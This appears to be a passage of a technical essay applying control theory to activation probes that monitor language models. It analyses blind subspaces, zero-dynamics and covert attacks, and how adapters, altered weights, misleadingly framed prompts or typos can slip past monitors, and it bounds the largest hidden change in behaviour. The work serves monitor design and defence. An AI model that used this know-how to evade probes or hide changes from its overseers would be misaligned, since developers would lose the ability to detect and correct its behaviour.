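For a real layer, A is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output number with respect to each input number. It approximates how the layer responds to small changes around one particular activation. If the layer is smooth, the approximation error grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling a change can quadruple the error.

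Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tested how much the Jacobian depends on the prompt. They compared 50 Jacobians in pairs at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the strongest output directions and their relative strengths match. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same topic, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers.

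These figures show how well one prompt's linear model carries over to another prompt, not how accurately it predicts the next activation. The score also compares only the directions that a layer writes most strongly, whereas the observability matrix depends on the directions the layer reads from. A middle-layer score of 0.5 is a reason to recompute the Jacobians for each conversation, especially since the Gemini probes described earlier read a middle layer.

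Skifstad and colleagues also offer indirect evidence that the approximation is useful. They linearized each layer once, around an average run, and used the result to calculate corrections that steer the model away from toxic text. Toxic continuations fell from 4.16% to 0.18% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B, a larger drop than with any of the seven methods they compared against. But their controller can tolerate a fairly rough model because it measures the actual activation at every layer and adjusts its correction. A calculation of what a monitor misses has no such feedback, so errors in the linear model would go uncorrected.

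### What measured layers do to a change

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobians of every layer in three moderately sized models, using 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. In the first five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was typically about a million times the smallest. The ratio dropped to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rose to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve. A layer with a ratio of a million may have full rank and still pass on some changes a million times more weakly than others, so the Gramian is a better guide than the rank.

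They also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. Rotation helps an observer. If a layer rotated the plane of x1 and x2 by 90 degrees, a probe reading x1 before and after the layer would obtain both coordinates, up to a sign. However, a random matrix of this size would have about 99% of its eigenvalues in complex pairs, so we can learn little from the count about what training has done.

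A more useful figure is the share of a layer's Jacobian J that comes from the layer's own computation rather than from copying its input forward. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this as the ratio of the overall size of J − I to that of J, which fell from 0.963 in Llama's early layers to 0.518 in its late ones. Where copying dominates, a probe that reads the same direction one layer later mostly repeats the earlier reading. Repeating a probe on neighbouring layers should therefore add more information early in the model than late, though nobody appears to have measured this with real monitors.

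Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians together to follow a change from a given layer to the end of the model, then calculated the effective rank of the product. This statistic counts directions according to their share of the total squared response, so ten equally strong directions give 10. In Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. It was 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B. An untrained copy of OLMo gave 326, so training cut the figure to about an eighth in that model.

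This suggests that probes in a model's late layers are a poor substitute for probes in its early layers. Late readings respond mainly to early changes along a few directions, so a small early change in any other direction is hard to detect from them.

Fernando and Guitchounts go further and write that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end", but effective rank can't establish this. Suppose a model amplified changes along seven directions a thousandfold and passed on changes along the other 4,089 at their original size. The effective rank would be about 7.1, yet no change would have shrunk. Whether a late probe could detect the unamplified changes would depend on how much its readings vary for other reasons.

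Their Jacobians also describe a single token that can attend only to itself, so they leave out any information that passes between tokens.

### Readings at other tokens

A change at one token can affect later tokens through attention, but only from the next layer up, because attention uses the activations entering a layer to change the activations leaving it. A probe on a later token at the same layer therefore can't detect the change, unless the change has already led the model to sample a different word.

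In principle, later tokens can supply enough extra rows. With 16 probes at each of 32 layers, each later token adds up to 496 rows for a change at the first layer, and eight later tokens can bring the total above the 4,096 needed. The readings may still be too weak, since a later token that gives the changed token 1% of its attention receives only a hundredth of the signal that full attention would bring.

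Monitors that read only the last token of a prompt rely on attention to carry all the relevant information to that token. Doda tested this on the probes that missed many harmful requests wrapped in a misleading frame. Doda could locate the original request in the text of 279 of the 696 missed prompts, and the same probe flagged all 279 when it read the tokens of that request.

Doda tried scoring every token and using the highest score. The monitor then flagged every wrapped request, but it also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. In Llama, the XSTest prompts had an average score of 0.229 at the last token but an average maximum of 0.998. High scores partway through a prompt are evidently common even in harmless prompts, so the 279 detections are weaker evidence than they first appear, and some may have had little to do with the harmful request.

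Doda then built a monitor that uses the order of the readings. It compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers and compares two hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical models of a sequence that switches between a few hidden conditions. Doda trained one on harmful prompts and the other on harmless ones, all in plain language. The score is how much better the first model fits the user's text than the second, averaged over tokens.

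| Model | Wrapped requests caught, last token | Wrapped requests caught, sequence | XSTest false alarms, last token | XSTest false alarms, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence monitor did better on both measures in all three models, but its 64 inputs also differ from the original probe's and contain much more of the direction that separates the missed prompts from harmless ones. In OLMo3, the share of that direction's squared length they contain rose from 3.2% to 33.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the better inputs rather than from following the sequence.

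The misleading frame around the harmful requests may also have helped the monitor flag them. XSTest consists of plain questions, so we can't tell from its false-alarm rate whether the monitor would flag a harmless request in the same frame. Doda presents the sequence monitor as a diagnostic tool and leaves tests that control for prompt length to future work.

Ordinary typing errors cause a different problem. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, ICML 2026) studied typos and missing punctuation that barely affect a model's answer, and found that such an edit rotates the readout direction by 43° to 56° at the altered token. The probe's weights are fixed, so the rotation must come from the activations. A vector that pointed exactly along the probe's weights and turned that far would keep 56% to 73% of its score. The effect fell below 15% within about ten tokens.

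That is still enough to make a probe that reads a single position less accurate. David and colleagues tested a probe for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider has planted in the material an AI agent reads. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, about three common typos per message, which were not meant to fool the probe, reduced the detection rate by 12 percentage points. Resetting the threshold did not recover all of the loss.

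Combining readings from several positions cut the loss to at most half a point when the typos were close together. When they were spread through the message, even the methods that pick out the most informative tokens lost about 3.8 points. Training the probe on text with typos left a similar loss, 3.7 points.

The best remedy was to apply the probe at a later token. David and colleagues copy the model's stored state, so that the conversation itself doesn't change, then append a short fixed text after the user's message in the copy and apply the probe there. Most of the disturbance has faded by that point, and the loss was only 0.6 points. They measured the rotation in three models but tested the probes only on Llama-3.1-8B.

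Reading even later might not help with Doda's missed requests, because the probe responded to them at the request itself but no longer did by the end of the prompt. To handle both problems, a monitor needs readings from the body of the message and from after it, and a rule for combining them that doesn't raise an alarm for every brief high score.

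## When a deliberate disturbance is undetectable

The observability matrix applies to a change that is present at the first reading and then evolves on its own, but an adversary may keep interfering. Someone who alters a model's weights can add to the residual stream at every layer, and a later addition can cancel the traces of an earlier one. Control engineers face the same problem in power grids and water networks. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) worked out when such interference leaves no trace in the readings.

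### Attacks as unknown inputs

They treat an attack as an unknown input u to a linear system. In the notation used so far, each step is

next state = Ax + Bu

readings = Mx + Du

B determines how the attack pushes the state, and D determines how it falsifies the readings. A state attack, such as taking water from a reservoir, acts only through B, while an output attack, such as tampering with a pressure gauge, acts only through D. The theory also covers accidents, such as a leak or a broken gauge, because the same equations describe them.

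An attack is undetectable if the readings match those of some normal run, which may have started from a different state. Suppose someone adds 100 metres to every position that a car's receiver reports. An untampered receiver on a car that started 100 metres further along would give the same readings, so nobody can detect the tampering from the readings alone. If the offset starts at the third reading, the receiver reports 0, 20, 140 and 160 metres instead of 0, 20, 40 and 60. No car at constant speed produces that series, so a monitor that checks readings against the law of motion can detect the tampering.

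Because the system is linear, if an attacked run from state x₁ gives the same readings as a normal run from x₂, then the same attack starting from x₁ − x₂ gives readings of zero throughout. To find the undetectable attacks, it is therefore enough to find those that keep every reading at zero from some starting state.

### Static and dynamic monitors

Pasqualetti and colleagues define a static monitor as one that checks each set of readings separately, without using A. Grid operators have long used one, the bad-data detector, which relies on having more sensors than are needed to determine the state. It finds the state that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the fit is poor. For example, if two receivers on the same car report positions of 5 and 7 metres, no position fits both readings.

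A state attack always passes this check because it changes the true state, and the sensors then measure the new state correctly. Static monitors in this sense therefore miss every attack that acts only on the dynamics. They also miss an output attack if a real change of state could have produced the same change in the readings.

The result doesn't transfer directly to probes. When the probes on an activation are linearly independent, as in the four-dimensional example, any combination of readings fits some activation, so a bad-data detector would never raise an alarm. Probes instead raise an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold that developers consider dangerous, so they catch a state attack that pushes a reading that far. A static monitor made of probes misses only changes in the blind subspace and changes that leave every reading below its threshold.

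A dynamic monitor uses A to check whether successive readings are consistent. The observer from the first section can do this by raising an alarm whenever the gap between the predicted and actual readings is not zero. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, proved that if the observer starts from the correct state and no undetectable attack exists, the gap stays at zero exactly when there is no attack. If the starting state is unknown, the gap takes time to settle, and an attack that fades at least as fast can go undetected during that time.

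A dynamic monitor misses an attack exactly when the attack, with some starting state, holds all readings at zero. Engineers call the motion of the state under this condition the *zero dynamics*. To find it, they look for a number λ, a nonzero state θ and an input g such that

Aθ + Bg = λθ and Mθ + Dg = 0

Suppose the initial state is shifted by θ and the attacker applies g, then λg, then λ²g, and so on. The difference in the state is Aθ + Bg = λθ after one step, λ²θ after two steps, and so on. Each reading changes by a multiple of Mθ + Dg, which is zero, so the readings look normal while the hidden difference grows if |λ| > 1 or shrinks toward zero if |λ| < 1.

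The four-dimensional example shows how much this adds to observability. Suppose that every layer has the same two probes and repeats the step that made e3 observable, adding 0.5·x3 to x2. Now suppose that an altered layer also subtracts 0.5 from x2 at each step. With θ = e3, B = e2 and g = −0.5,

Aθ + Bg = (0, 0.5, 1, 0) + (0, −0.5, 0, 0) = e3

so λ = 1. The change persists, the behaviour stays 2 higher, and no reading changes. The direction e3 is observable, but an adversary who can write to x2 can hide it. Control theorists call the set of starting states that some input can hide the *weakly unobservable subspace*. Here it contains e3 and e4, while the unobservable subspace contains only e4. A developer who worries about altered weights should calculate the larger one.

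Pasqualetti and colleagues also show how to find the smallest number of state variables and sensors an attacker must control to remain undetectable. For each λ and θ, they count the nonzero entries of (λI − A)θ and Mθ, where I is the identity matrix, and take the smallest total. In the example, λ = 1 and θ = e3 give a total of one. A defender wants the smallest total to be large.

### Two power grids

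The IEEE 14-bus system is a standard test grid whose 14 buses are the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. In the version Pasqualetti and colleagues studied, sensors measure the power entering or leaving every bus, the power flowing along every line, and the angle of one generator's rotor.

An attacker who falsifies as few as four of the power readings can escape a static check. Each of the grid's variables affects only a few power readings. If the attacker falsifies exactly those readings in the right proportions, the full set of readings fits a different but possible state of the grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, demonstrated such attacks in simulations of IEEE test grids and discussed their practical constraints.

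A dynamic monitor detects any falsification of the power readings in this grid, however many the attacker controls, provided that the rotor angle is measured exactly. The whole state is observable from that angle over time, so the monitor can reconstruct the state, calculate what the power readings should be, and compare them with the reported ones. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the grid and on protecting the angle sensor, which may be expensive. It also assumes that the attacker does not disturb the grid itself.

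State attacks are more relevant to activation monitors because the developer calculates the probes' readings on its own servers. Pasqualetti and colleagues studied a state attack on a smaller grid with three generators and six buses. The sensors measured the angle and speed of the first generator. Suitable unmeasured disturbances at two buses made the other two generators unstable while the first kept running normally.

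This happens because every path through the grid from the disturbances to the sensors passes through the same variables, so the disturbances can cancel each other before they reach a sensor. The paper proves that, for almost all numerical values, a grid whose starting state is known has no undetectable attack if each disturbance has a separate path to a sensor. Replacing the speed sensor with one at the sixth bus created two separate paths. Undetectable attacks then remained only for a monitor that didn't know the starting state. The exponents that govern these attacks all have negative real parts, so the hidden changes would die away.

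Two sensors can't provide three separate paths. A similar counting argument applies to probes, though nobody appears to have published it. Suppose an adapter writes in 8 directions at each of 32 layers, and each layer has 2 probes. For one token, the adapter's writes amount to 256 numbers, and the probes give 64 readings. In the linear approximation, at least 192 dimensions of possible writes leave every reading unchanged. This count is pessimistic for the defender, because a real adapter must produce the 256 numbers with the same fixed weights for every text and so can't choose them freely.

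### After the last probe

A monitor takes only a finite number of readings, and Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, analysed this case. Suppose that the attacker can't falsify the readings, so D = 0, and that inputs u₀, u₁ and u₂ follow three successive readings. The readings change by

0, then MBu₀, then MABu₀ + MBu₁

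The input u₂ doesn't appear in the readings because it enters after the last one. The input u₁ appears only through MB, so it is also invisible if it enters in the blind subspace.

In the four-dimensional example, suppose that the first two layers have probes and that the activation is (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) at both. Adding e3 at the second layer makes the activation there (0.2, 0.1, 1, 0). The behaviour x1 + 2·x3 rises from 0.2 to 2.2, but no probe reading changes at either layer. Comparing the layers with the previous section's formula, x1 + 4 × (second-layer x2 − first-layer x2), still gives 0.2, because x3 was still 0 when the second layer's step would have copied it into x2.

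If a third layer repeats the step and has the same probes, its x2 reading rises to 0.6. Applying the same formula to the second and third layers gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2, which is correct. Chen and colleagues give an exact condition under which an attack that has gone undetected so far can stay undetected however long the monitor keeps reading. In this example, the change can stay hidden only if something keeps canceling its effect on x2.

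They also studied detectors that know part or all of the starting state. A detector with partial knowledge can catch attacks whose readings would look normal only if the known part had a different value. With complete knowledge, the only undetectable attacks are those that don't change any reading. If layers are the time steps, a developer has complete knowledge, because the text determines the activations that enter the first layer. That would expose the equivalent of the car's 100-metre offset, but not the change at the second layer.

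The last probe should therefore sit late in the model, so that little of the computation that produces the behaviour happens after it. A probe in a middle layer, like the one in Gemini, can't detect anything that later layers add at the same token. But late probes can't replace early ones, because late activations respond strongly to only a few early directions. A developer who can probe only two layers has a reason to choose layers that are far apart.

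A change after the last probe may still affect which token the model samples, so probes at later tokens can detect its effects if the monitor is still running. A probe that stops at the end of the prompt misses anything that enters afterwards, such as an opening that someone else has written for the model's answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) pairs a probe on the prompt with another on the first five tokens of the answer. The second probe stops the response if it detects such an opening, and one token turned out to be enough to do this.

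In a Llama model, the answer probe perfectly separated harmful conversations from harmless ones, including those with another kind of manipulated prompt. In a Mistral model, a probe trained on the planted openings didn't detect the other kind, so moving a probe later doesn't guarantee that it will generalize across kinds of manipulation.

### Secret test signals

An active monitor is a dynamic monitor that also injects its own signal and checks the response. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that in a linear system, injecting a signal doesn't change which attacks are undetectable, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal.

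The proof uses the fact that responses in a linear system add. During a test, the readings are the sum of what the system and the attack would have produced without the test and what the test signal produces by itself. If an attack is undetectable without the test, its readings match those of some normal run. The test adds the same response to both sets of readings, so they still match, and the attack remains undetectable whether or not the attacker knows about the test.

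Secret signals do help against replay attacks, in which an intruder records a period of normal readings and plays them back while interfering with the system. Suppose the car's operator briefly presses the accelerator at a random moment. The replayed readings don't include the resulting change in speed, which exposes the intruder. But if the intruder instead adds 100 metres to the true position readings, they still show the burst of speed, and the operator detects nothing wrong. An attacker who knows the dynamics could do better than replay, so Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay isn't the worst case.

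Engineers call such a signal a watermark. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes watermarking as adding random noise to some of the inputs and checking that the system responds as expected from its dynamics. The noise also disturbs the system it protects. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) looked for the best trade-off between detection and control performance when the operator doesn't know the system's parameters, and proved that their procedure converges to it.

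How much the worst case matters depends on what attackers know and can do. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, classify attackers by their knowledge of the system, the data they can read and the signals they can disrupt. A replay attack needs recordings, while a zero-dynamics attack needs a model of the system. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) notes that uncertainty about a real system prevents attackers from determining the hidden direction exactly, which weakens the classic attack. But variants designed for uncertain systems still have a negligible effect on the output.

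Some undetectable attacks need very little knowledge of the system. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated a thief stealing water from a reservoir in a network with 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors. The thief had to control one pump and one sensor and know how the reservoir's pressure affected the pump, but didn't need to know the starting state or the rest of the network. If there had also been a flow sensor between the reservoir and the pump, the thief would have had to falsify its reading too.

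The theorem on active monitors is weaker for language models because a transformer's responses to separate changes don't simply add up. Suppose a layer adds the product x3·x4 to x2. While x4 is zero, changing x3 doesn't affect the x2 reading. If the monitor sets x4 to 1 in a copy of the run, raising x3 by 1 raises the x2 reading by 1. This layer is hypothetical, but attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the activations. In a nonlinear system, a test signal can therefore expose a change that no passive reading shows. Keeping the test secret matters because an adversary who knew about it could prepare for it.

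David and colleagues append fixed text before applying their probe. This already has the form of an active test, although the text was not secret.

### Kernel attacks and measuring the input

In many factories, a control station sends commands to the equipment and receives readings back over a network, where an intruder can alter both. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the *kernel space* as the set of all pairs of commands and readings that fit the model of the equipment. The set has this name because a detector that compares predicted and actual readings maps every such pair to a gap of zero. An attack is a *kernel attack* if the commands the station sent and the readings it received form one of these pairs.

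Replay attacks, attacks through the zero dynamics, and covert attacks are all kernel attacks. In a covert attack, the intruder alters the commands and then subtracts the effect from the readings. A better observer doesn't help, because every linear detector of this type computes a filtered version of the same gap. The gap is zero under these attacks, so the filtered version is zero too. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that takes the readings of linear probes as input.

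The remedy is to measure more, because the gap has only as many components as there are readings and can't cover the commands as well. Ding and colleagues add a second set of signals, calculated from the commands that actually reach the equipment. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that any attack that changes the equipment's behaviour is detectable from the commands received and the true outputs. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, where the attack enters through an unmeasured input. The extra signals must return to the station over the same network, where an intruder who knew their encoding could falsify them too, so Ding and colleagues keep changing the encoding.

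A developer who runs a language model on its own servers has no such network between the model and the monitor. It could record a layer's input and output, recompute the output from a trusted copy of the weights, and compare the two. The comparison would reveal any vector added by something other than the layer, whatever its direction. This applies the control theory result, and would take about as much compute as running the layer again, though occasional checks would take less.

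The comparison can't detect an alteration that the trusted copy already contains, because the layer then does what its weights specify. Dahlem and Vieira address this problem by checking a property of the adapter before the server loads it. Their guarantee doesn't cover a compromised server, where recomputation would help.

### Which assumptions carry over

Developers know a model's weights exactly, whereas grid operators know their grids only approximately. Linear dynamics only approximate the model's behavior, which limits the attacker too. A hidden change may become detectable if it grows, or if a different prompt changes the Jacobians so that the cancellation fails.

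Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker, who knows the system and its full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Someone who writes prompts for a closed model knows almost none of this. The publisher of an adapter for an open model knows the base weights but perhaps not the probes. Within the limits of the linear model, a proof that no undetectable attack exists would therefore apply to weaker attackers too, but an undetectable attack could exist without anyone being able to find it.

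Noise makes detection harder in both fields. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that an attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, and that noise lets other attacks hide by imitating its statistics. A language model given the same tokens twice computes nearly the same activations, so its sensor noise is small. But readings vary a lot between ordinary conversations, and a threshold has to allow for that. A monitor that could compare the run with an undisturbed copy would easily detect a disturbance too small to stand out from this variation.

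The idea of a normal run changes most. A harmful prompt doesn't disturb the dynamics, because every activation still follows from the text through the model's own weights. Checking whether the readings are consistent with each other therefore won't detect it, however many layers the check covers. For prompts, "normal" has to mean harmless, and a harmful prompt is undetectable to a set of probes if some harmless prompt produces the same readings. An exact match may not exist, because there are finitely many prompts of any given length. The developer then has to estimate from labelled examples how close the readings of harmful and harmless prompts can be.

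## Which unseen directions can change behaviour

Every practical set of probes leaves thousands of directions unread, so a defender needs to know which ones matter. The test for a live direction compared the probes with one part of the model, the matrix V. Replacing V with everything the model computes after the probed layer extends the comparison to the model's actual output.

### Measuring a direction's effect

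Suppose a change δ enters the residual stream at some layer. The remaining layers turn it into a change in the scores, or logits, of all the tokens in the vocabulary. In the linear approximation, the logits change by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits.

A change in the logits doesn't always change the output. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, leaves every probability the same. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, therefore measure the effect on the probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

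KL = Σ p · log(p / p′)

Here p is a token's probability before the change, p′ is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Let u be the change in the logits. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to each logit is p′ − p, which is zero at u = 0, so the first-order term vanishes. The matrix of second derivatives at that point is the Fisher matrix,

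F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For small changes the KL divergence is therefore about ½uᵀFu. Multiplying this out shows that uᵀFu is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If all the logits rise equally, the variance is zero. Substituting u = Jδ gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀKδ, with K = JᵀFJ

K is called the *pullback Fisher operator* because it carries the Fisher matrix back from the output to an earlier layer. A direction is output-sensitive if δᵀKδ is large for a small δ along it, and *prediction-null* if Kδ = 0. K has the same form as the observability Gramian W, but uses the next token's probabilities in place of the monitor's readings.

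In the four-dimensional example, suppose the model chooses between two tokens, one that begins a compliant reply and one that begins a refusal. Let the first token's logit minus the second's be x1 + 2·x3, and let b = (1, 0, 2, 0) be the row of coefficients. When the tokens are equally likely, K = 0.25·bᵀb, so δᵀKδ is 1 for e3, 0.25 for e1 and zero for e2 and e4. The formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.5 for a change of e3, and the exact value is 0.43.

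The result depends on how likely the model already is to comply. If that probability is 0.99, the factor of 0.25 becomes 0.99 × 0.01, and compliance appears about 25 times less sensitive to every direction.

Mudarisov and colleagues start from the training loss and show that its curvature around an activation equals K plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder shrinks as the model's prediction improves. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the same matrix for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applies K to the Pythia family of open models.

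A developer doesn't have to store K, which would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries for one token of a typical model. To multiply K by a vector, the developer runs one forward derivative calculation for J, multiplies the result by F, which takes little compute, and runs one backward pass for Jᵀ. Mudarisov and colleagues estimate that their measurements on 32 passages of 512 tokens take about 0.8 GPU hours for a model with one billion parameters and 6 for one with nine billion.

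### Sensitive and null directions in real models

Mudarisov and colleagues tested ten open models with one to nine billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. They used text from WikiText, OpenWebText and FineWeb.

They first tested the formula ½δᵀKδ by adding random changes of several sizes to the activations, running the remaining layers, and comparing the actual KL divergence with the prediction. The formula predicted poorly for the smallest changes and well for moderate ones. They then changed the activations along the directions with the largest K. There, the predictions were best for the smallest changes and generally worsened as the changes grew. This difference could arise because a tiny random change has too little effect to distinguish from numerical error, while a tiny change in a sensitive direction has a measurable effect.

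K was much worse at predicting the ordinary training loss, which compares the model's output with the actual next token. K measures how much the output moves but not which way. The loss has a nonzero slope, so its first-order term dominates for small changes. The same applies to a monitor that protects one specific behaviour, because the score for that behaviour also changes in proportion to δ.

The main test compared two groups of directions at each layer. The sensitive group contained the directions in which K is largest, and everything perpendicular to them was treated as null. Changes in the sensitive directions altered the output by orders of magnitude more than equal-sized changes in the null directions at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the end of the model. Some gap was inevitable because K was used to choose the directions for their sensitivity, but the test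 confirms that the difference persists for changes large enough to measure.

They also found that the effective rank of K grows gradually with depth but stays far below the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues give medians for three models, using a slightly different definition of effective rank:

| Model | Dimensions | Layers measured | Effective rank of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 18, 29, 117, 131 |
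| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 8, 16, 24 | 4.3, 5.6, 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 6, 18, 27 | 3.2, 4.5, 6.1 |

The GPT-2 figures are exact. For the two larger models, Wang and colleagues kept only the 50 strongest directions and the roughly 1,000 tokens that carry most of the probability, so those figures could not exceed 50. The approximation suits steering, but it could discard a direction that matters only for unlikely tokens, and a safety monitor may need to cover that direction.

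As with the layer Jacobians, the remaining directions can still have an effect when the effective rank is low. Wang and colleagues prove that a direction is exactly null at one layer only if the layer maps it to a null direction at the next. If the layer's Jacobian is invertible, both layers therefore have the same number of null dimensions. In early layers, they measured many directions with weak effects, and a large enough change along one of these can still alter the output.

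Their steering experiments give some evidence that K is useful at practical sizes. They used K to find the change that shifts one grammatical feature, such as verb tense, while disturbing other predictions least. Compared with five existing methods, using K reduced the disturbance by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 and 1.8 to 3.6 in the early and middle layers of the larger models. At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, using K gave no significant advantage over ignoring it.

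### The worst change a monitor can miss

A dangerous change has a large effect on the output and a small effect on the readings, so the natural measure is the ratio

δᵀKδ / δᵀWδ

No published work appears to combine K with the Gramian of a set of probes. The calculation below applies control theory and is not an established result about language models.

If the monitor detects only changes with δᵀWδ above ε², and λ is the largest value of the ratio δᵀKδ/δᵀWδ, an undetected change can cause a KL divergence of at most about ½λε². Standard software can compute λ, which is the largest *generalized eigenvalue* of K and W, meaning the largest number for which Kδ = λWδ has a solution outside the kernel of W. The ratio is unbounded if a direction that W misses affects the output.

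With probes on the first layer only, e3 has an effect of 1 and an energy of 0, so the ratio of effect to energy is unbounded. With the same probes on both layers, its energy is 0.25 and its ratio is 4. But e3 is no longer the worst direction, because the ratio reaches 8.1 along (0.03, −0.25, 1, 0), which is close to the lowest-energy change found earlier.

K and W have to be considered together, because the unit change with the largest effect and the one with the smallest nonzero energy point in different directions. Dividing the largest effect, 1.25, by the smallest nonzero energy, 0.117, would give 10.7, which overstates the danger.

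K also counts harmless changes, such as a switch between synonyms. A developer who cares about one behaviour can replace K with a row of weights b, where bδ is the change in that behaviour. In a real model, b could be the gradient of the logit difference between a complying word and a refusing one.

To find the largest hidden change in the behaviour, let R be the observability matrix, so that W = RᵀR. The monitor misses δ when the length of Rδ is at most ε. Suppose first that b lies in the range of W. Then b = cR for some row of weights c, so the behaviour is a weighted sum of the readings, as in the test for an inert pair. This gives

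bδ = c(Rδ) ≤ |c| · ε

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Several choices of c may work, and the shortest gives the tightest bound. Its squared length is bW⁺bᵀ, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts W on the directions it responds to and maps the others to zero. Therefore

largest hidden change = ε · √(bW⁺bᵀ)

The change δ = εW⁺bᵀ / √(bW⁺bᵀ) reaches this value. If b is outside the range of W, some change satisfies Wδ = 0 and bδ ≠ 0. Every multiple of this change is also invisible, so the hidden effect has no limit.

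In the example, if only the first layer is probed, the range of W contains only x1 and x2. Since b also depends on x3, the hidden change is unbounded. With both layers probed, W⁺bᵀ = (0.5, −4, 16, 0), so bW⁺bᵀ = 0.5 + 32 = 32.5 and the largest hidden change is about 5.7ε. If ε is 0.1, the behaviour can rise by 0.57 while no single reading moves by more than about 0.07.

The two-layer formula for the behaviour magnifies noise by about the same factor, because both factors come from putting large weights on small differences between readings. Adding a probe can lower the factor.

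### How the alarm rule and the size of the change affect the bound

The formula applies to an alarm based on the total size of the change in the readings. If each of the four readings instead has its own alarm for moving more than ε in either direction, the behaviour can change by up to 9ε without setting one off. If the alarms respond only to high readings, the behaviour can change without limit even with both layers, as in the earlier case of (0, −0.5, 1, 0).

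The size of ε also depends on how much the readings vary between ordinary conversations. If they vary by 1 and the monitor has no undisturbed run to compare with, ε is at least 1, and the behaviour could change by nearly 6 without the monitor detecting it.

For a real set of probes, the hidden change will usually be unbounded. A behaviour's gradient may have 4,096 entries, while 16 probes at each of 32 layers supply only 512 rows, so the gradient is unlikely to lie exactly in the space those rows span. To get a finite bound, the developer has to assume a limit r on the length of δ. With the first layer's probes alone, the hidden change in the example is then at most 2r + ε, because x3 can change by at most r.

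A common numerical shortcut, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix (αI), can conceal this problem. Wang and colleagues use it to satisfy the same range condition in the theorem they use for steering. That theorem reverses the calculation here by fixing the change in a concept and finding the smallest disturbance that produces it, with K in place of W. If a developer added αI to W for the first layer's probes, with α = 0.01, the formula would give about 20ε for a change that is actually unbounded. That figure is meaningful only if the developer intends α as a penalty on the size of the change.

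### Precedents in control theory

Control engineers have long treated the need to stay undetected as a limit on how severe an attack can be. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) defines an attack as stealthy if it keeps the detector's output at or below the alarm threshold, and gives an example of a stealthy attack that does significant damage.

Teixeira and colleagues calculated the worst impact an attacker can have by adding a constant bias to a system's signals. One matrix gives the bias's eventual effect on the state, and another gives its effect on the alarm signal. They multiply each matrix by its own transpose and find the worst impact from the largest generalized eigenvalue of the resulting pair, which is the same calculation as for K and W. The attacker may have to introduce the bias gradually, since a sudden start could trigger the alarm before the signals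 settle.

For attacks that vary over time, the corresponding measure is the *output-to-output gain*, the largest loss of performance that an attack can cause while the energy of the detector's output stays below a threshold. In *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study when this gain becomes infinite in systems with one input. This happens when the detector has growing zero dynamics that the performance measure doesn't share, and can also happen when the detector responds much more weakly than the system to very rapid signals.

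What counts as severe also matters. Sun, Cho and Hwang (2022), in *On Attack Detection and Identification for the Cyber-Physical System*, object to measuring damage by the whole state, because some of its variables may have no physical importance. They choose a set of safety-critical quantities and call a type of attack detectable if any attack of that type that moves these quantities by at least some δ must also move the readings by at least some ε. The row b corresponds to their safety-critical quantities.

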